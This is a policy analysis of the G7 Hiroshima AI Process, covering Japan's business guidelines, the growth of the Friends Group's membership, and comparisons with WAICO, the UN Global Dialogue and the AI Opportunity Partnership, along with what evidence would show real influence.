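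Japan's guidelines for businesses are more explicitly connected to the Hiroshima AI Process. MIC and the economy ministry published the first version in April 2024 and version 1.2 in March 2026. MIC gives several reasons for the latest update, including the spread of AI agents, the new AI Act, and international discussions such as the Hiroshima AI Process. Citing the process is direct evidence of its influence, but AI agents and the new Act would probably have required an update anyway.

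Japan is also an unusual case because it chaired the G7 when the Code was written, and MIC both helps write the business guidelines and runs the Friends Group. Japanese officials may have carried their own preferences into the G7's texts and then back into domestic policy. The guidelines are therefore weak evidence of whether joining the group changes policy in Kenya or Peru.

Singapore and Japan plan to map the Code of Conduct against the Expanded ASEAN Guide through an ASEAN working group that Singapore chairs, according to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. This would extend such comparisons further beyond the G7. In this kind of mapping, officials note where the two texts agree, where one is stricter, and where one covers something the other omits. If both recommend testing before release, for instance, a developer in Singapore could keep one set of test records for both.

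That would improve interoperability and save companies some paperwork. It would not create a duty to test, and a regulator would still have to decide whether to accept the same records. The Action Plan also describes only what Singapore and Japan intend to do. According to MIC, the digital ministers of Japan and ASEAN adopted a joint statement in 2026 on promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Japan uses the same phrase for the Hiroshima AI Process, which suggests some diplomatic influence, but sharing the wording does not change the rules.

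Overlap between two sets of rules also does not show that one caused the other. OECD's *Bridging frameworks* discusses where version 2.0 of the questionnaire and the European Union's rules overlap and differ. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the Hiroshima summit, so the EU would have regulated AI even without the Code. ASEAN's guide and the Code may agree because their drafters drew on the same earlier principles.

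### The G7's statement of October 2026

The G7 has continued to build on the Hiroshima AI Process. In a declaration of 29 May 2026, its digital ministers praised the revised Reporting Framework and welcomed the Friends Group's expansion among developing countries. They met again online on 20 October, and France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of the most capable AI models.

According to 春夏冬, the October statement covers misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons, as well as unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. Ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. These topics largely repeat the Code. The newer element is the call for governments to coordinate on understanding and sharing information about risks and incidents. The statement also raises the option of a dedicated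 high-level group that could bring together digital, cybersecurity, financial and foreign-policy officials if a serious problem developed quickly, but the ministers did not decide to create one.

The statement relies on the Code only indirectly. It builds partly on the Hiroshima AI Process, and its list of existing work that governments could use includes the Reporting Framework, technical standards bodies, and an international network on measuring and evaluating AI, but not the Code itself. Cooperation with developers remains voluntary, so the statement strengthens the framework's diplomatic standing without giving companies a new obligation.

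Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting that Japan would use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values. According to the same article, the group had grown to 70 countries and regions by August, but a larger membership does not by itself lead to more reporting.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence about companies would come from repeated reports. At least 15 of the 25 organizations that reported in the first round pledged to use version 2.0, so researchers may soon be able to compare their answers over time. But a practice may appear for the first time in 2026 only because of a new question. Companies would have to say when and why they adopted the practice, and researchers would need to compare them with similar companies that did not report. Independent audits could then establish whether companies actually follow the practice.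 Evidence that a buyer had rejected a supplier because of its answers would support the claim about public pressure.

The best evidence of influence on governments would be a law or guideline from a member outside the G7 that cites the Hiroshima texts. A citation alone could be a courtesy, so the evidence would be more convincing if officials had added a requirement to a draft because of the Code, or if a regulator had agreed to accept a company's Hiroshima report as partial proof of compliance.

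The sceptics' case would be stronger if companies submitted nearly the same answers year after year, or if the OECD kept a company on its list after a serious incident contradicted that company's report.

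## Whether a group that began with the G7 can speak for other countries

Seven governments and the European Union wrote the Code of Conduct. MIC notes that Japan wanted the Friends Group to reach other countries, and the membership list is the best evidence of how far it has succeeded.

### Who belongs

MIC has named 12 of the members that joined after the launch. The August 2026 figure comes from 春夏冬, and the rest of the table comes from MIC's notices, lists and slides.

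| Date | Countries and regions | Members that had joined since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (launch) | 49 | – |
| December 2024 | 55 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia, Viet Nam |
| October 2025 | 58 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt |
| November 2025 | 59 | One, not named |
| February 2026 | 62 | Philippines, Senegal, Peru |
| March 2026 | 66 | Four, not named |
| August 2026 | 70 | Four, not named |

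Switzerland and Kazakhstan can be identified as two of the nine unnamed members. Switzerland had presumably joined by March 2026, because it sent a ministerial-level representative to that month's meeting, where MIC counted Brazil as the only observer. Safin reports in *Japan noted Kazakhstan's strong potential in the field of AI* that Japan's communications minister welcomed Kazakhstan's participation in the group.

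The latest known complete list of members, which MIC published in October 2025, contains 57 states and the European Union.

| Region | States | In the OECD | Outside the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 31 | 25 | 6 |
| East, South and Southeast Asia | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| The Americas | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Africa | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Middle East, including Türkiye | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Oceania | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 57 | 37 | 20 |

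More than half of the group's states were European, and nearly two-thirds belonged to the OECD. Switzerland was the only OECD country missing from the group. Of the 20 states outside the OECD, five were members of the European Union and the other 15 belonged to neither body.

OECD countries make up a smaller share of the group than they did at its launch. Assuming no country has left, 36 of the 48 founding members were in the OECD and none were in Africa. The United Arab Emirates was the only Arab country, according to Arab News Japan. Of the 12 later members that MIC has named, all except Israel are outside the OECD. Still, only four of Africa's 54 states (Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal) are named members.

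The number of member states also understates the group's reach by population, since India, the United States, Indonesia and Nigeria, four of the world's six most populous countries, all belong. The October 2025 list did not include the other two, China and Pakistan, or Brazil, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. It is unclear whether China asked to join, received an invitation or had any interest.

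### The argument that shared rules can start small

Japanese officials argue that a wider membership makes the G7's work something other countries share. According to MIC, State Minister Adachi said at the first Tokyo meeting that Japan would promote international rule-making by helping countries reach a common understanding of their problems. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs goes further, saying that implementation of the Guiding Principles and the Code is already spreading across the Global South. That claim is premature, given how few organisations outside the G7 have reported.

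The OECD's AI Principles are a good precedent for a text from mostly rich countries winning much wider support. The OECD adopted them in May 2019, and a month later the G20, whose members include China, India, Russia and Brazil, adopted AI principles drawn from them. Japan chaired the G20 that year, so its officials had recently seen this happen.

Seven fairly similar democracies can also agree on details that would probably stall in a larger negotiation, such as the Code's list of seven risks. Other governments can then adopt the parts that suit them, since membership doesn't bind them to the rest. The G7 described both the Guiding Principles and the Code as living documents, so countries that took no part in the drafting could in theory help revise them.

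The G20 precedent applies only in part, however, because G20 governments adopted the principles in their own forum and under their own name, and could have changed the wording or refused. Members of the Friends Group have had no comparable vote on the Hiroshima texts.

### The argument for a universal forum

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN secretary-general's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of outside experts, found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries were party to all of them. These must be the G7 members, because one of the initiatives was a 2023 statement by G7 ministers. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue at the UN, where every member state could take part.

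*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, similarly argues that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are badly under-represented in it. The commentary is not a neutral source, because it promotes an organisation that China founded and hosts. But the UN panel, which had no such interest, had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier.

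The Friends Group partly answers this objection, because governments outside the G7 can now attend its meetings and lead its projects. It has done less to change who writes the Hiroshima AI Process's documents. CAIDP's timeline of the process shows successive G7 presidencies taking the main decisions: Italy on the Reporting Framework in 2024, then Canada, then France. At least three of the ten countries in the 2024 pilot of the questionnaire must have been outside the G7, but the participants were organisations rather than governments.

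At the March 2026 meeting, the OECD told members that it was launching a pilot of the revised questionnaire, which gave them a chance to suggest changes. The OECD released the final version ten weeks later. Governments may have sent comments in that time, but no published account attributes a change to a member outside the G7. The Action Plan is the only text on record that the group issued in its own name ("we, the Friends Group"). It lists projects and contains no new principles.

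Universal forums tend to produce less detailed texts. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI by consensus. It had 123 co-sponsors, including the G7 countries, China and Kenya, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. No G7 text can match that support, but the resolution contains nothing as specific as the Code's instructions for a company about to release a model.

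The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A small group can write useful guidance that other countries choose to adopt. But it can speak for those countries only if their governments have some control over what it says. The Friends Group can fairly claim to have supporters outside the G7, but not yet to represent them.

### Three other ways to organise cooperation

The closest thing to a rival to the Friends Group is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance on AI. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). China was the first to ratify the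 agreement, on 6 November, through a decision of its legislature's Standing Committee (2026).

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that governments adopted on 22 September 2024, as Iida notes. The General Assembly settled the terms of the Dialogue and of a scientific panel by consensus in August 2025. The United States and China disagreed at the Dialogue in July 2026. American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap, open-source models as a public good, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which cites Reuters.

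Thirty-five countries signed the joint statement of the AI Opportunity Partnership, an American initiative, in Washington in June 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The joint statement favours pro-innovation regulation, private investment, and secure supplies of energy, minerals and chips, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*.

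| Initiative | Founding text | Membership | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends Group | No published charter; members support the spirit of the G7's 2023 texts | 66 in March 2026; 70 by August | None published |
| WAICO | Treaty, signed July 2026 | 38 founding members | States ratify the treaty; official summaries give aims but no rules for AI developers |
| UN Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion only |
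| AI Opportunity Partnership | Joint statement, June 2026 | 35 signatories | A shared approach; no penalties reported |

WAICO has the firmest legal basis of the four, but a treaty can create an organisation without regulating AI, and China's published summaries emphasise help for poorer countries. Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, reports that China plans 5,000 training opportunities over five years and regional centres for AI applications. WAICO is still being set up, so nobody can yet compare its results with those of the Friends Group.

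WAICO isn't universal either. It has fewer members than the Friends Group, and none of the signatories identified so far belong to the OECD. But it has more African members, at least 13 compared with the Friends Group's four. China's diplomats also lead a separate UN group with a similar name, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Zambia co-chairs it, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI* (2026).

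### Ten countries in both the Friends Group and WAICO

At least ten Friends Group members have also signed the WAICO agreement, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. China's foreign ministry named only a few of the July signatories. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) named six and counted the others by region. Starr gives the fullest list, with 28 names. Adding Pakistan, which the ministry named but Starr omitted, brings the total to 29 and matches AsiaOne's regional totals. Brunei and Viet Nam signed two weeks later in front of a Chinese assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

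| Country | Evidence of Friends Group membership | Evidence of WAICO signature |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Laos | Official list, October 2025 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Brunei, Viet Nam | Official list, October 2025 | Fudan University, from a Chinese notice |
| Serbia | Official list, October 2025 | Press: AsiaOne, Starr |
| Cambodia, Kenya, Malaysia | Official list, October 2025 | Press: Starr |
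| Senegal | MIC's slides, February 2026 | Press: Starr |
| Kazakhstan | Press: Safin, on a Japanese minister's remarks | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

Official sources on both sides therefore confirm the claim for Indonesia and Laos, and nearly confirm it for Brunei and Viet Nam. For the other six countries, at least one of the claim's two parts depends on press reports, though nothing contradicts them.

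Ten of the Friends Group's 70 members have signed the WAICO agreement. These ten matter disproportionately to Japan's claim of reaching beyond the rich world, because they are more than half of the 19 members outside the OECD and EU whose names are known.

Several of the rest have moved closer to the United States. Argentina, India, the Philippines, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI. Pax Silica had 24 members in June 2026, and at least 21 of them are in the Friends Group. Kazakhstan is the only one of the 19 in both Pax Silica and WAICO. Egypt, Nigeria, Peru and Thailand appear in neither.

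### A bridge, or a list that costs nothing to join

One explanation is that the Friends Group connects rival camps. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, and his Cambodian counterpart gave the ministerial keynotes at the March 2026 meeting, and both countries signed the WAICO agreement four months later. American and European officials could hear from such governments in Tokyo without anyone having to choose a side. Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed for Indonesia, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, according to Starr.

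Six ASEAN members belong to both the Friends Group and WAICO. If the planned comparison of the Code with ASEAN's guidance showed their officials that the Code matched what they already recommended at home, they could bring parts of it into WAICO's discussions. There is no public record of China taking part in a Friends Group meeting.

The other, simpler explanation is that joining the Friends Group requires so little that membership reveals almost nothing about where a government stands. Kazakhstan is the clearest case. Its deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the American statement in Washington and the Chinese-led treaty in Shanghai within weeks of each other, and the country also supports the Hiroshima AI Process. Safin reports that when Kazakhstan's ambassador met Japan's communications minister, the minister's priorities were training specialists, language models in national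 languages and digital infrastructure. A government interested in those things has good reason to accept help from everyone who offers it.

Brazil complicates both explanations. It took part in Japan's events in March 2026 without joining the Friends Group, then became a founding member of WAICO in July. If membership of the Friends Group carries almost no obligations, Brazil's decision not to join suggests that some governments attach a political meaning to it. They may see joining as an endorsement of a G7 project, which could be awkward for a country that wants a larger role for the Global South.

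For most of the ten, the more convincing explanation on present evidence is that joining asked little of them. None of them is known to have given anything up by signing in Shanghai. Such easy membership could still help bridge the two sides, because governments that distrust each other are more likely to meet in a group that asks little of them. But there is no sign that either side has taken up an idea from the other.

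### Evidence that would decide the question

A revision of the Guiding Principles or the Code would be the best test. If the G7 consulted the whole Friends Group on a draft and then changed it at the request of, say, Kenya or Indonesia, later members would have helped write the text. A record of a proposal the G7 rejected would also be informative, since it would show that members were trying to shape the text. If the G7 revised the Code without consulting the other members and then asked them to welcome it, the objection about authorship would be hard to answer.

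The UN's Global Dialogue, due to meet again in New York in 2027, could be another test. A member outside the G7 could argue there for the Code's approach, such as published safety reports, when it had nothing to gain from Japan. It would be more convincing still if one of the ten countries proposed something similar inside WAICO, where China is the host and the proposal might be unwelcome.

The strongest evidence of members' support for the Friends Group would come if Chinese or American officials asked governments to drop one of their memberships. A member that stayed in the group despite some harm to its interests would be showing real support. If several left quietly, the group's size would have been very weak evidence of support.
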